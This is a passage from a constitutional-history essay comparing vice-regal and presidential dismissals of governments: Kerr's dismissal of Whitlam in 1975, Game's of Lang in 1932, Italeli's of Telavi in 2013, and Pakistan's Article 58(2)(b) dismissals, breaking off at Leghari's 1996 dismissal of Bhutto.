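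The Coalition was more vulnerable over how it got its majority. In ten of the 25 Senate vacancies between 1951 and 1972, a state government from a rival party accepted a replacement from the departing senator's side. Queensland's government justified choosing Albert Field in 1975 by pointing to Labor's refusal to offer it three names. As Rodan points out, the replacement senator from New South Wales voted against deferring the budget, so the Queensland vacancy gave the Coalition the numbers to defer it. Fraser did not choose Field, but his plan depended on the seat. None of this affects Barwick's argument, which depends only on whether the Senate has granted supply.

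The harder question is whether losing supply in the Senate obliges a prime minister to resign or advise an election. Whitlam accepted that losing it in the House of Representatives would create that duty. Barwick argued that the duty also applies in the Senate, because a prime minister who cannot get supply through both elected houses is in the same position as a British prime minister who has lost the confidence of the House of Commons. Labor replied that a government answers only to the House of Representatives.

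Under Barwick's analogy, an opposition that controls the Senate could force an election whenever it expected to win. The senators responsible might not face the voters themselves, because Barwick left the caretaker free to advise an election for the House alone. Albanese (2025), in *50th anniversary of The Dismissal*, objected that a prime minister with a majority in the House and nearly two years left should decide when to hold an election. But Labor's view is awkward too, because it lets the Senate cut off the government's money and lets the government stay in office without it. One house had to give way, and Kerr acted as though a rule settled which one, but neither the Constitution nor past practice did.

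The argument also gives little guidance about what Kerr should have done once the Senate had passed the budget and Whitlam had the confidence of the House. Kerr telephoned Sir Anthony Mason, a High Court judge and close friend, about the House's vote against Fraser. Mason (2012), in *Mason Disputes Details But Largely Confirms Kerr’s Account Of Their Discussions*, recalled telling him that the vote was irrelevant because Fraser held office only to take the country to an election. A better defence of Kerr's decision not to restore Whitlam is that the Coalition had let the budget through because Fraser had promised an election. Whitlam wanted to return to office and, as he told Charteris, choose his own time for an election, so restoring him would have given him the budget without the election the Coalition had demanded in exchange.

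### Whether Kerr acted too soon

When Kerr acted, the claim that Whitlam could not obtain supply was still a prediction, because the Senate had only deferred the budget and the money had not yet run out. A week earlier, Charteris had advised Kerr to use the reserve powers only "at the very end when there is demonstrably no other course" (Australian Monarchist League, *Letters From The Palace*, 1975). He agreed with Kerr that the crisis was still political rather than constitutional, and thought Fraser might look for a way to retreat if public opinion kept moving against him.

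Kerr saw no sign that either side would give way. Labor hoped that a few Coalition senators would give in. Some Liberals disliked the tactic, but none had broken ranks by 11 November. Kerr also had to consider the last date for calling an election before Christmas. If he missed it, the government might have run out of money with no election possible until the new year.

A government can survive for a time without supply. Monash Lens' *Whitlam dismissal 50 years on* cites the one example Twomey found in a parliamentary system like Australia's, the colony of Victoria in 1865, where the government borrowed from a bank. It also points to the United States, where government shutdowns have become common. The Australian banks were less willing to help in 1975, and Kerr had heard that some considered Whitlam's scheme legally dubious.

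Sir William Heseltine, then the Queen's assistant private secretary, later said that he and Charteris thought Kerr had acted "too precipitously", according to the Australian Monarchist League's *Sir William Heseltine Interviewed*. Six days after the dismissal, however, Charteris wrote to Kerr that no critic had been able to tell him what Kerr should have done instead. One plausible answer is that Kerr should have waited another week or two, which would have given the senators more time to back down but risked unpaid wages and a summer without an election. Kerr acted on the last convenient date for an election, but the government could still have paid its bills after that date.

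### The missing warning

Mason wrote that he had told Kerr as early as August to offer Whitlam an election before dismissing him. He thought this was fair, and he pointed out that Whitlam would do better to fight an election as prime minister than after being dismissed. Over dinner on 9 November, Kerr said he would simply hand Whitlam a letter. When Mason repeated his advice, Kerr replied, "I know that." Mason also warned that people might call Kerr deceptive.

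In his letter to the Palace of 20 November, Kerr explained why he had not given Whitlam 24 hours to decide. He argued that Whitlam might have demanded his recall, which would have drawn in the Queen and might have left a new Governor-General, unfamiliar with the crisis, facing the same stubborn prime minister. Kerr wrote that he could not take that risk "for the sake of the Monarchy".

This is a good reason not to give a day's notice, but Kerr could still have told Whitlam at the meeting that he would sign the dismissal unless Whitlam agreed to an election within the hour. It was about 2 am in London, and Charteris had told Kerr that a request for his recall would take "considerable comings and goings". If Whitlam had tried to phone London, Kerr could have dismissed him at once.

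Kerr's defenders answer that Whitlam knew the danger. John Howard, a junior Coalition member in 1975 and later prime minister, told AAP that Whitlam "just assumed that Kerr was his man", as The Nightly's *Gough Whitlam dismissal* reported. Leeser notes that Whitlam told reporters that day he would not say Kerr had misled him. Leeser also argues that Whitlam could have saved his job during the meeting by offering an election instead of talking of contacting the Palace. Kerr's letter from that day makes this doubtful, because he wrote that he had already signed the document ending Whitlam's commission.

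Whitlam could have known that the Governor-General had the power to dismiss him without knowing that Sir John Kerr was about to use it. He refused to advise an election because he thought he could refuse safely, and only a warning was likely to show whether he would still refuse once he knew the risk.

By the fiftieth anniversary, Kerr's failure to warn Whitlam had become the criticism that crossed party lines. Malcolm Turnbull, a former Liberal prime minister, believes that Kerr should have warned him, according to Jenny Hocking's *Why Didn't They Warn Whitlam*. Hocking, who is Whitlam's biographer, regards the silence as a breach of the basic duty of the office, since Bagehot's three rights include the right to warn. Sam Mostyn, the Governor-General in 2025, said in *50th Anniversary of The Dismissal, Museum of Australian Democracy, Canberra* (2025) that she was not judging Kerr, but that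 she could not imagine a modern prime minister being surprised in this way. Mason ended his statement by saying that Kerr had done his duty in every respect except for not warning Whitlam.

### The judges Kerr consulted

Kerr had made up his mind before he asked Barwick for advice, as both men acknowledged at the time. Barwick's letter gave Kerr some protection afterwards, and Charteris described the dismissal as "buttressed" by it. Whitlam had told Kerr not to consult the Chief Justice, according to Mason, and Kerr did not tell Whitlam that he was ignoring the instruction.

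Critics object that Barwick had been a minister in a Liberal government, and that a judge should not advise on a matter that might come before his own court. Barwick thought this one was unlikely to, but Kerr was less certain. About a week before the dismissal, Kerr asked Mason whether the Chief Justice would sit on such a case if he had already given an opinion. Leeser points out that earlier chief justices had advised governors-general, and that in 1951 Labor itself had called on a Governor-General to consult one. Precedent therefore supports Barwick's readiness to advise. Albanese considers the advice wrong as well as improper, and his claim that it was wrong is an objection to the argument from supply.

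Mason's part was less conventional, because he advised Kerr in private conversations over about three months and the public did not learn the full extent of his advice until 2012. He drafted a dismissal letter at Kerr's request, which he says Kerr did not use, and on 10 November he told Barwick that the formal advice was "OK". Mason admits telling Kerr that he was relieved Kerr had decided, but denies encouraging him. Hocking rejects this denial in Pearls and Irritations' *Anthony Mason’s legacy* (2026), arguing that drafting the letter clearly encouraged Kerr, and that nobody can check whether Kerr used the draft because Mason never released it. She also doubts that Mason urged a warning, because he approved Barwick's advice, which did not mention one. But Barwick's letter dealt with Kerr's authority rather than how to conduct the meeting, so Mason could have agreed with it and still wanted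 a warning.

Since the dismissal, Australian judges have become unwilling to advise in a crisis. Twomey, in *Parliament, the Executive and Vice-Regal Reserve Powers*, attributes this to the attacks on Barwick and Mason and to stricter rules separating courts from government. Canadian judges still give such advice. An Australian Governor-General who distrusts the government's lawyers now has fewer people to ask for legal advice.

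### What the Palace letters show

Kerr and the Palace exchanged letters throughout his term, and his official secretary deposited 212 of them with the National Archives in 1978. The Archives treated them as Kerr's personal papers, which allowed the Queen to keep them closed until at least 2027. Hocking sued for their release in 2016, arguing that they were government records and so open to the public after about 30 years. She lost in the Federal Court and again on appeal, but the High Court ruled for her six to one in May 2020. The Archives published the letters on 14 July 2020.

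The Palace letters contain no instruction to dismiss Whitlam. Kerr wrote on 11 November that he had not told the Palace in advance because the responsibility was his and it was better for the Queen not to know. Charteris praised him for this. Twomey concluded in The Conversation's *Palace letters show the queen did not advise, or encourage, Kerr* that the Palace had given no "green light". Charteris had accepted that the powers existed and left Kerr to decide whether the time had come to use them.

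Hocking's main charge, made in Pearls and Irritations' *The Queen’s coup and the role of King Charles*, is that the Queen and Prince Charles knew by September 1975 that Kerr was considering dismissal, and neither objected nor told Whitlam. Charteris's letter of 2 October partly supports this, because it shows that Kerr had told the prince he feared Whitlam would ask the Queen to remove him as Governor-General. But the letter does not mention dismissing Whitlam, and Kerr could also have feared removal for refusing to sign a budget that the Senate had not passed, a possibility the letter discusses at some length.

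Others see encouragement in the tone of the letters. Chris Wallace, in The Conversation's *Palace letters reveal the palace’s fingerprints on the dismissal*, points to a handwritten postscript in which Charteris mentioned Eugene Forsey, a Canadian authority on the reserve powers. Former prime ministers also disagree, but not along party lines. Inside Story reports that the Liberal Malcolm Turnbull thinks some of the letters can be read as encouraging Kerr, while Labor's Paul Keating dismisses the idea of a royal conspiracy as "tilting at shadows".

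The letters show that the Palace influenced Kerr without directing him. Charteris reassured him that the reserve powers still existed, which mattered because the government's lawyers doubted it. Charteris also gave Kerr more reason for secrecy by confirming that the Queen would have to accept advice to remove Kerr. But his clearest advice on timing was to wait, and Kerr acted soon afterwards. The letters are not enough to establish what people said in conversations such as the prince's talks with Kerr in Papua New Guinea that September.

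### Whether the election settled the question

The Coalition won more than 53 per cent of first-preference votes in December 1975, and Leeser calls the result "a resounding endorsement" of Kerr's decision. Albanese, from the other side of politics, replied that it "does not wash any of that away". The result is weaker evidence than Leeser suggests. Voters were choosing a government rather than judging Kerr. In his letter of 17 November, Charteris quoted a politician's remark that nobody can fight an election on one issue. Labor had also lost the Bass by-election in June, and might well have lost an election that Whitlam called himself.

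The election result also came too late to justify Kerr's decision on 11 November. If it could, a Whitlam victory would have made the dismissal wrong, even though Kerr would have known and done the same things. Kerr did not rely on a Coalition victory. He told the Palace that day that Whitlam "may well" win and said he accepted the consequences.

Kerr kept no power for himself, and voters could have returned Whitlam at the election within five weeks, which answers the critics who have called the dismissal a coup. The voters' choice was not neutral, however, because the dismissal had made Fraser prime minister and Whitlam a challenger. The election limited the damage that a mistaken dismissal could do, but it did not show that this dismissal was right.

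### Changes to the Senate, and failures to change the rest

Fraser's government corrected one of the abuses that had helped it to power. In May 1977 voters approved a constitutional amendment requiring states to replace a departing senator with someone from the same party. It won a majority in every state and 73 per cent of the national vote. Had the amendment been in force in 1975, the Coalition would have lacked the majority to defer the budget, but it would still have had the votes to reject it outright.

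The Senate kept its power over supply. Evans campaigned to remove that power, to protect any prime minister with a majority in the House, and to codify the reserve powers, but found too little support to win a referendum. As Attorney-General he tried fixed parliamentary terms instead. Under fixed terms, an opposition that forced an early election would usually have won only a short period in office, so it would have had less reason to block supply. Colleagues persuaded the Prime Minister, Bob Hawke, that a government should not give up its choice of election date, and the referendum never took place. The Spectator Australia argues that someone would have tried to remove the power if the dismissal had been as terrible as critics claim, but Evans's experience suggests that critics did try and could not get as far as a vote.

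The newer proposals address different parts of the problem. In *Senate unfixed 50 years on*, Hull (2025) proposes letting the previous year's supply continue whenever the Senate blocks a new budget, so that an opposition could no longer cut off the government's money. The Australian Republican Movement's 2022 plan would instead stop the head of state from dismissing a prime minister who has the confidence of the lower house. Because that plan leaves the Senate's power alone, a dispute like the one in 1975 could become a long shutdown, according to Monash Lens.

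Codifying the reserve powers has proved no easier. Griffith (1999), in *Constitutional Monarchy or Republic*, describes the options that a government committee examined in 1993:

- state in the Constitution that the existing conventions continue
- put the conventions in a separate authoritative document
- let parliament set them out in legislation
- list in the Constitution the circumstances in which the head of state may act

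The committee leaned towards some form of codification but worried that codification would make the Constitution rigid. Keating's government rejected it in 1995 because it doubted that anyone could write rules that covered every contingency and won general support. A constitutional convention in 1998 chose simply to state that the powers and conventions continued, which would have left the dispute about supply unresolved.

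### The 1999 republic model

The 1998 convention also recommended replacing the monarch and Governor-General with a president, and the government put the convention's model to a referendum on 6 November 1999. The Prime Minister would nominate a candidate to a joint sitting of parliament, and two-thirds of its members would have to agree (Referendum Taskforce, 1999). A president would therefore need support from both main parties. The Prime Minister, however, could remove the president with only a signed document, effective at once. The House would have to vote on the removal within 30 days, but a vote against it would not reinstate the president.

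Warning a prime minister would have been riskier for a president under the 1999 model than for Kerr in 1975. Whitlam could only ask the Queen to remove Kerr, and her officials could delay. Under the 1999 model, a prime minister could have removed the president immediately. Crowned Republic's *The Second Referendum Model*, a monarchist critique, compared this to letting "one of the captains" send off the referee. One submission published by the Parliament of Australia proposed requiring a president to give 72 hours' notice before dismissing a prime minister. It also proposed delaying the prime minister's power to remove the president. Without that delay, the notice would be of little use, because the prime minister could remove the president before it expired.

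Earlier republican models gave the president more protection. The plan that Keating adopted in 1995 required a two-thirds vote of parliament to appoint or remove a president. Under that rule Whitlam could not have removed Kerr without the Coalition's votes, so Kerr would have lost his main reason for secrecy. But an opposition with just over a third of the seats could also have protected a president who favoured it.

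About 55 per cent of voters, and a majority in every state, rejected the 1999 proposal. Some republicans voted no because they wanted to elect the president directly. Evans expects the next proposal to offer direct election, and warns that a president with a popular mandate may feel freer than an appointed Governor-General to use the powers that Kerr used.

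## New South Wales, 1932, and Tuvalu, 2013: dismissals on narrower grounds

Kerr dismissed Whitlam for failing to obtain supply, a ground many people still do not accept. Two other representatives of the Crown have removed a head of government for more specific reasons. In May 1932 Sir Philip Game, the Governor of New South Wales, dismissed the state's premier, Jack Lang, for ordering officials to break federal law, and left the final decision to the voters. In August 2013 Sir Iakoba Italeli, the Governor-General of the Pacific country of Tuvalu, dismissed the Prime Minister, Willy Telavi, whose side was keeping parliament from holding a vote of no confidence. Italeli left the final decision to parliament.

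### Lang's fight with the federal government

Lang led a Labor government during the Great Depression. *When Jack Lang was dismissed as Premier of New South Wales* (Rhodes, 2016) describes him as an unashamed socialist who wanted to stop paying off foreign debts. He withheld interest on the state's overseas loans and put unemployment relief first, according to the Museum of Australian Democracy's *Sir Philip Woolcott Game*. Time magazine put the unpaid interest at more than 3.5 million dollars.

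The federal government passed a law to prevent the default and used it to claim the state's revenue. Lang tried to keep the money out of its reach. His government withdrew £1 million from the bank, according to Museums of History NSW's *13 May 1932*. On 12 April 1932 the state Treasury instructed all departments by circular to stop paying by cheque, collect revenue in cash, keep the cash out of the banks and send it to the Treasury, by rail if that helped.

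In early May the federal government published a proclamation and a notice under its new law. On 10 May Lang's department nevertheless confirmed that the April instructions still applied. The cabinet argued that revenue must first be used to pay the people who collect it, and that making them work unpaid would be slavery.

### Game's ultimatum

Game asked Lang for a copy of the circular on 12 May and dismissed him the next day. *Mr Lang's Exit* (1932), a newspaper report, reprinted their letters in full after the new premier released them. After reading the circular, Game wrote that it directed public servants to break federal law and that he could not let the Crown be part of that. He gave Lang until 11 am the next day to prove that the instructions were lawful or withdraw them.

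Lang received this letter at 6 pm. He replied that the circular "cannot possibly be withdrawn" and complained that Game could hardly claim not to be pressing him while setting such a deadline. Game noted that Lang had not disputed the breach of federal law and invited him to discuss it. When they met at 3 pm on 13 May, Lang neither admitted nor denied a breach. He said that his ministers were determined to keep essential services running and asked Game to put his views in writing.

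Game replied that it was not for him to judge whether ministers had a good reason to break the law. He said that if they could not run essential services lawfully, he had a duty to look for ministers who could, and the present ones should resign. Lang refused, and Game wrote that he was seeking other advisers.

Unlike Whitlam, Lang therefore knew what he had to do to keep his job. Game could safely tell him because Lang had no quick way to remove him. Lang had tried in March 1931, when he told his law officers to draft a request for Game's recall, according to another newspaper report, *N.S.W. Governor*. But the request had to go to the British government, which could refuse it, whereas the Queen would have had to accept Whitlam's advice.

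Game appointed the opposition leader, Bertram Stevens, as premier. Voters heavily defeated Lang at an election on 11 June, 29 days after the dismissal.

### Illegality as a ground

Lang's dismissal drew immediate legal criticism. Time reported that Albert Piddington, the judge who headed the state's Industrial Commission, resigned in protest and wrote a tract arguing that Game had acted unconstitutionally. Herbert Evatt made the more lasting objection in his 1936 book on the reserve powers. According to the Auckland Star's *Lang's Dismissal* (1936), Evatt thought a governor could hardly justify dismissing ministers merely by saying they had broken the law if a competent court could decide the question and enforce its decision.

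Evatt's objection has some force against Game, a retired air force officer who relied on his own reading of a federal proclamation. Game also required Lang to prove that the circular was lawful, and gave him 17 hours, most of them overnight. A court would have heard both sides and explained its decision. Game insisted that the matter could not wait over the weekend, but he did not explain in his letters what harm a few more days would have done.

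However, Lang never argued that the circular was lawful, so there was little legal dispute for a court to settle. His government had also arranged its finances to escape enforcement by holding cash in the Treasury, which an order to the banks would not have reached. A court could have issued orders against ministers and officials instead, and if Lang had defied those, Evatt's objection would no longer have applied. The objection is therefore mainly that a governor should let the courts act first, which Game did not do.

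Game also had a reason for acting that a court could not have resolved. Ministers govern in the Crown's name, and he thought keeping them in office would make the Crown a party to the breach. This reasoning needs a limit, because governments often break the law by mistake and courts correct them without anyone losing office. Twomey offers one, suggesting that the rule of law might justify dismissing a leader who "persists in serious breaches". Lang persisted after a written warning, and his circular applied to the whole state government.

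### How Telavi lost his majority

Tuvalu's parliament had 15 members in 2013, who elected the prime minister. Telavi's finance minister, Lotoala Metia, died on 21 December 2012, which left seven members on each side. The constitution required a by-election as soon as practicable, but Telavi, who was the minister responsible for elections, did not issue the notice that would start one. He argued that traditional leaders on Metia's island had intimidated Metia's supporters, so the vote could not be free and fair. The leaders replied that the island was peaceful, and that another island had held a by-election within about a month in 2012.

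The Attorney General asked for a legal opinion on 6 February 2013, but the court had to cancel a sitting and did not rule until 24 May. The High Court of Tuvalu (2013) held that Telavi had to issue the notice and had no power to delay it, and that if he feared intimidation, his duty was to provide enough resources to control it. The opposition won the by-election on 28 June, which gave it eight seats to the government's seven.

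Telavi then declined to call parliament. The constitution allowed up to 12 months between sessions, so he could have waited until December, according to Pacific Media Watch's *Tuvalu* (2013). On 3 July Italeli himself summoned parliament to meet on 30 July.

Italeli had a precedent for this. In 2003 another Tuvaluan prime minister had apparently lost his majority in a by-election, and his cabinet advised the Governor-General not to recall parliament for several months. In the High Court of Tuvalu's *Amasone v Attorney General* (2003), the Chief Justice explained what the Governor-General could do:

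1. Consider whether the evidence suggests that the cabinet is delaying parliament to avoid defeat, and ask the prime minister for information if necessary.
2. If so, certify in writing that it is impracticable to follow the cabinet's advice.
3. Consult anyone suitable and choose a date for parliament to meet.
4. Report the decision to the cabinet and the Speaker.

The same judgment held that only a vote in parliament can show that a government has lost its majority, so the Governor-General may not decide the point himself, however strong the evidence. Courts in Solomon Islands had held that a prime minister who stays on without a majority loses the right to advise the Governor-General. The Chief Justice thought this principle might suit Tuvalu but found no basis for it in the country's constitution.

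### The dismissal on 1 August

Parliament met on 30 July, and the health minister resigned his seat that day. On 31 July the Speaker, Sir Kamuta Latasi, adjourned parliament for six weeks, until voters could fill the vacancy. New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, RNZ, reported his reasons in *Tuvalu opposition claims country in crisis* (2013). He argued that parliament could not hold a vote of no confidence while a seat was vacant, and that the vote needed a two-thirds majority. Both claims were wrong under the constitution then in force, as published in the Constitute Project's *Tuvalu 1986 (rev. 2010)* (1986). Parliament could do business despite a vacancy, and a majority of all its members could bring down a government. The constitution did require a two-thirds majority to remove the Speaker.

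On 1 August Italeli summoned parliament for the following day. He also issued a proclamation that removed Telavi and appointed the opposition leader, Enele Sopoaga, as caretaker prime minister. Rulers' *August 2013* (2013), a chronology of changes of government, dates the dismissal to 1 August, and news outlets reported it the next day.

Reports conflict on whether Telavi had tried to remove Italeli before Italeli dismissed him. An AFP report published by Fox News, *Pacific's Tuvalu wracked by constitutional crisis*, described Telavi's letter asking the Queen to remove Italeli as a response to the dismissal. In RNZ's *Tensions rise in Tuvalu as parliament meets against PM's wishes* (2013), opposition member Taukelina Finikaso said that Telavi had already announced he would remove the Governor-General.

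Telavi's account largely supports Finikaso. He told Radio Australia that he had tried to see Italeli, concluded that Italeli had no time for him, and decided with his cabinet to remove Italeli for no longer cooperating with the government. Pacific Media Watch adds that Telavi did this when he heard that Italeli had called parliament. Telavi probably announced his decision while still in office, and the reports would agree if he wrote to the Queen only after he was out of office. The Queen never confirmed the removal.

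Italeli had more reason than Kerr to fear being removed first. Tuvalu's constitution let the monarch remove him without cause on the Prime Minister's advice. Telavi had to consult members of parliament in confidence beforehand, but did not need their agreement. If the head of state did not act on binding advice within seven days, the constitution treated the advice as carried out, and a prime minister who certified the matter as urgent could set a shorter deadline. On a plain reading, the Palace could not have protected Italeli by delaying, though Twomey thinks it could have protected Kerr that way.

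### Whether Italeli could dismiss Telavi

Parliament met on Friday 2 August, and members argued about whether Italeli's proclamation was legal. They then passed the motion of no confidence by eight votes to four, with the Speaker abstaining. They elected Sopoaga prime minister over the weekend, and he took office on 5 August.

Telavi maintained that Italeli had no power to dismiss him. In RNZ's *Tuvalu's former prime minister stands by recent actions* (2013), he said the proclamation cited no particular section of the constitution, and that Italeli had earlier told one of the islands he had no reserve powers to help it. The constitution's text favours Telavi. It listed the ways a prime minister could lose office, and let the Governor-General remove one only for physical or mental incapacity, after a medical investigation. Parliament was to choose any new prime minister, and if the office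 fell vacant, the existing cabinet stayed on as caretakers until parliament had chosen. None of these provisions allowed Italeli to appoint the opposition leader, even for a few days.

The best argument for Italeli is that the government's side was blocking the only procedure that could remove it. Loss of confidence is the most widely accepted ground for dismissal, but a leader who can prevent the vote can also prevent anyone from proving that confidence has been lost. If obstruction is itself a ground for dismissal, the Governor-General does not have to decide whether the leader has a majority, only whether someone is preventing parliament from finding out.

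But Italeli may not have needed to dismiss Telavi. On 1 August the Attorney General took the question of the summons to the High Court, which ruled the same day. In *Parliamentary Rules of Procedure; ex parte Originating Summons by Attorney General* (2013), the Chief Justice upheld both of Italeli's proclamations summoning parliament and declared that the Speaker could not use a vacant seat as a reason to refuse a vote. The ruling meant that the vote should go ahead on 2 August whoever was prime minister. Removing Telavi gave Italeli no control over the Speaker, who had adjourned parliament, but it may have protected Italeli from being removed before the vote.

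The Chief Justice left two further questions until he had heard from other parties. RNZ's *Legality of new Tuvalu government hinges on court decision* (2013) quoted Finikaso, by then in the new government, as saying that the Attorney General had also asked whether the two attempted removals were legal. The court does not appear to have decided this. The confidence vote had made the answer largely irrelevant in practice, because a government that lost such a vote automatically lost office, whether or not Italeli had validly dismissed its leader the day before.

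Parliament replaced Tuvalu's constitution in 2023. Devpolicy's *Tuvalu constitution updated* (2023) reports that the changes included a new way of nominating the Governor-General, so that the post can rotate among the country's eight islands.

### What the warnings and referrals achieved

Lang could have ended the breach by withdrawing his circular, and Telavi could have supported an immediate vote. A warning suits grounds like these because a leader who heeds it removes the need for a dismissal. Game warned Lang, who ignored the warning, which at least showed that his refusal was deliberate. Italeli appears to have given Telavi no warning of dismissal, although his summons on 3 July had shown that he was willing to override the government. Because Telavi was trying to remove him, Italeli had less time than Game for an exchange of letters.

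Tuvalu also provides evidence for and against Evatt's view that courts should deal with illegality. The High Court ruled on the Speaker's adjournment within a day, but it took over three months to rule on the by-election, and Telavi remained in office without a majority during that time. Requiring the holder of a reserve power to go to court first is workable if the court can act within a day or so, but otherwise it rewards delay.

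Game could not usefully have referred Lang's dismissal to the lower house, where Labor had a majority. The obvious alternative was an election, which could show whom voters wanted as premier but not whether the circular had been illegal. Italeli's referral matched his reason for dismissing Telavi much more closely, because the dispute was about whether Telavi still had parliament's support, and parliament voted on that the next day. RNZ's *Motion of no confidence debate underway in Tuvalu* (2013) quotes Sopoaga as saying that Italeli had appointed him specifically to see that vote through. Sopoaga was a caretaker for four days, while Stevens was premier for 29 days before the election.

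## Pakistan, 1985 to 2010: a dismissal power written into the constitution

Pakistan wrote the grounds for removing a government into its constitution, which Australian reformers have repeatedly failed to do. Earlier, a Governor-General had acted without such limits. In April 1953 Ghulam Muhammad, the Queen's representative, dismissed the Prime Minister, Khawaja Nazimuddin, weeks after the assembly had passed Nazimuddin's budget. Ministers served at the Governor-General's pleasure, as they do in Australia. In 1954 Ghulam Muhammad also dissolved the assembly. A provincial court ruled against him, but the Federal Court reversed the ruling because the law under which the provincial court had acted lacked the Governor-General's assent.

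The 1973 constitution, by contrast, allowed the president, who had by then replaced the Governor-General, to dissolve the National Assembly (the lower house) only on the prime minister's advice.

### Article 58(2)(b)

General Zia-ul-Haq took power in a coup in July 1977 and later became president. According to Shahzad, in *From Loyalty to Dismissal*, he agreed to restore the constitution only if parliament first passed amendments that preserved much of his authority. His first version, issued in March 1985, let the president dissolve the Assembly whenever he thought an election necessary. Parliament debated the change for some months and narrowed it. The *Constitution (Eighth Amendment) Act, 1985* (1985) allowed the president to dissolve the Assembly on either of two grounds:

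- (a) the Assembly had passed a vote of no confidence in the prime minister, and no other member was likely to command a majority
- (b) in the president's opinion, the government "cannot be carried on in accordance with the provisions of the Constitution", and an election was necessary

Dissolution also ended the prime minister's government. The president then appointed a caretaker, and an election had to follow within 90 days.

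A session of the Assembly had to establish the facts for ground (a). Ground (b) depended on the president's opinion, and the Act did not define what kind of failure qualified. Another section let the president dismiss a prime minister without dissolving the Assembly, but only if he was satisfied that the prime minister had lost the majority and then let the Assembly vote on it. Presidents removed four governments between 1988 and 1996, all under ground (b), which required no vote.

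The Act also barred anyone from challenging the president's discretionary acts "on any ground whatsoever". The courts reviewed the dissolutions anyway.

### 1988 and 1990

Zia was the first to use the power, dismissing Muhammad Khan Junejo, a prime minister he had chosen, on 29 May 1988. According to Shahzad, Junejo had begun to act as though he held real power. Zia said the Assembly had not achieved the purposes for which voters elected it, and that law and order had broken down. The dismissal removed Zia's only rival in government, but Zia died in an air crash that August.

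The Lahore High Court ruled in September that such general grounds could not justify dissolving an elected house, but it refused to restore the Assembly. The Express Tribune's *elec-tion-ary* (2013) recounts that Junejo declared himself prime minister regardless. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling, then upheld it, but did not restore the Assembly or the government. According to a history of the constitutional article on PLJ Law Site, the judgment established that courts could review a dissolution and that the president needed objective grounds for one. It also showed presidents that an unlawful dissolution could succeed. Benazir Bhutto, whose party had been Zia's main opponent, became prime minister after the November election.

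Zia's successor, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, dismissed Bhutto on 6 August 1990. Among the reasons he gave were vote-buying to defeat a no-confidence motion against her, a lack of serious legislation, disorder in the province of Sindh and misuse of public funds. Bhutto had survived the motion, so he could not use ground (a). The Supreme Court examined the government's evidence and upheld the dissolution, with two judges dissenting.

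Nawaz Sharif won the October election. The Supreme Court found 22 years later that Ishaq Khan and two generals had violated the constitution by helping a group of politicians win that election (judgment printed in Business Recorder, 2012). The president had therefore dismissed a government and then interfered in the election that was supposed to let voters judge the dismissal.

### 1993: the court restores Sharif

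Sharif and Ishaq Khan fell out partly over the dismissal power itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Political Crisis Shakes Pakistani Government* traced the dispute to Sharif's announcement early in 1993 that he meant to repeal the Eighth Amendment. McGirk's *Court returns Sharif to power in Pakistan* (1993) reported that the two broke when Sharif challenged the president's right to choose the head of the army. Sharif denied that they had disagreed over the appointment. On 17 April he accused the president on television of conspiring against his government, and Ishaq Khan dissolved the Assembly the next day.

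The president read out eight grounds at a news conference, which the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *JPRS Report* (1993) transcribed. A few concerned the constitution directly. He said Sharif had bypassed the bodies through which the provinces share in federal decisions, and had issued ordinances without consulting the cabinet. Others were ordinary charges against a government, such as corruption, wasteful spending and the harassment of opponents and journalists. He also cited Sharif's speech as subversion of the constitution.

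Ishaq Khan's first ground for dismissing Sharif was that opposition members and some of Sharif's own side had resigned in large numbers, so the Assembly no longer represented the people. But the opposition wanted an election, and Farooq Leghari, a senior member of Bhutto's party, had helped to assure the president in secret that the party would support him if he dismissed Sharif. The resignations were therefore poor evidence that government had become impossible. Ishaq Khan could have tested Sharif's support by requiring a confidence vote. Instead, he appointed a caretaker prime minister, whose cabinet included Bhutto's husband, and set an election for 14 July.

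Sharif petitioned the Supreme Court without going through a high court first. Eleven judges sat daily for a month, and on 26 May they ruled for him by ten to one. The Chief Justice, Nasim Hasan Shah, said that the president had acted "in a fit of anger" and that the dissolution was unconstitutional. Sharif returned as prime minister in place of the caretaker, and the July election did not take place.

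The charges were almost identical to those against Bhutto in 1990, as countrystudies.us' *Struggle Between Nawaz Sharif and Ishaq Khan* points out. The court had different evidence before it when it upheld one dissolution and struck down the next, but a president reading both rulings would have struggled to predict which charges, and how much proof, would satisfy it next time.

### Why the restored government fell

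The ruling restored Sharif as prime minister, but Ishaq Khan remained president. Shahzad reports that the president announced he would dismiss Sharif again under the same article. Parliament could not easily remove a president, and Ishaq Khan's term still had months to run.

The fight moved to Punjab, where more than half of Pakistanis lived. Ishaq Khan had not dissolved the provincial assemblies in April, but Punjab's members had abandoned Sharif once he lost power, replacing his ally as chief minister with an opponent, Manzoor Wattoo. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Sharif's supporters tried to remove Wattoo. Wattoo advised the provincial governor, whom the president had appointed, to dissolve the assembly, and the governor did so on 29 May. The Lahore High Court restored it on 28 June. According to the Provincial Assembly of the Punjab, the governor dissolved it again within minutes.

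Sharif then ordered federal rule in Punjab, and the president blocked the order, as Dawn's *An overview of 1993 general elections a pile of dirty linen* recounts. Bhutto, who wanted an early election, threatened to lead thousands of supporters in a march on the capital. Macartney's *Pakistani leaders decide to quit* (1993) describes how the army persuaded her to call it off and pushed Sharif and the president into a series of stormy meetings. Both men resigned on 18 July, 53 days after the court had restored Sharif. The president dissolved the Assembly on Sharif's advice, the ordinary route that the 1973 constitution had provided. Bhutto's party won the most seats in October, and she became prime minister again.

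The judges could decide whether the dissolution was lawful, but they could not make Sharif and President Ishaq Khan work together. Sharif needed the president's cooperation to govern, and his return gave Ishaq Khan another reason to obstruct him. A court that reverses a dismissal may therefore also need to decide who keeps the dismissal power in the meantime.

### 1996: the loyal president

Bhutto lacked the two-thirds majority needed to repeal the Eighth Amendment, so she relied on choosing a president she could trust. She nominated Leghari and said that his election made Article 58(2)(b) irrelevant for the next five years. Like Whitlam with Kerr, she overestimated how far the man she chose would feel bound to her. Leghari resented being kept out of decisions, and he believed the government had failed to defend him over a bank scandal. He chose an army chief without consulting her. In September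 1996 Sharif, now leading the opposition, met him and urged him to use Article 58(2)(b).

When Bhutto heard rumours of a dismissal, she sent two colleagues to ask Leghari. By her account, he replied that he would not dismiss her even with a gun to his head. He dismissed her on 5 November 1996, citing corruption, police killings in Karachi and her government's resistance to a Supreme Court ruling on how to appoint judges. In *President Leghari's Order of November 5, 1996* (1996) he complained that ministers had delayed carrying out that ruling for more than six months. Shahzad thinks he included the ruling as a ground because he feared the courts might reinstate her.

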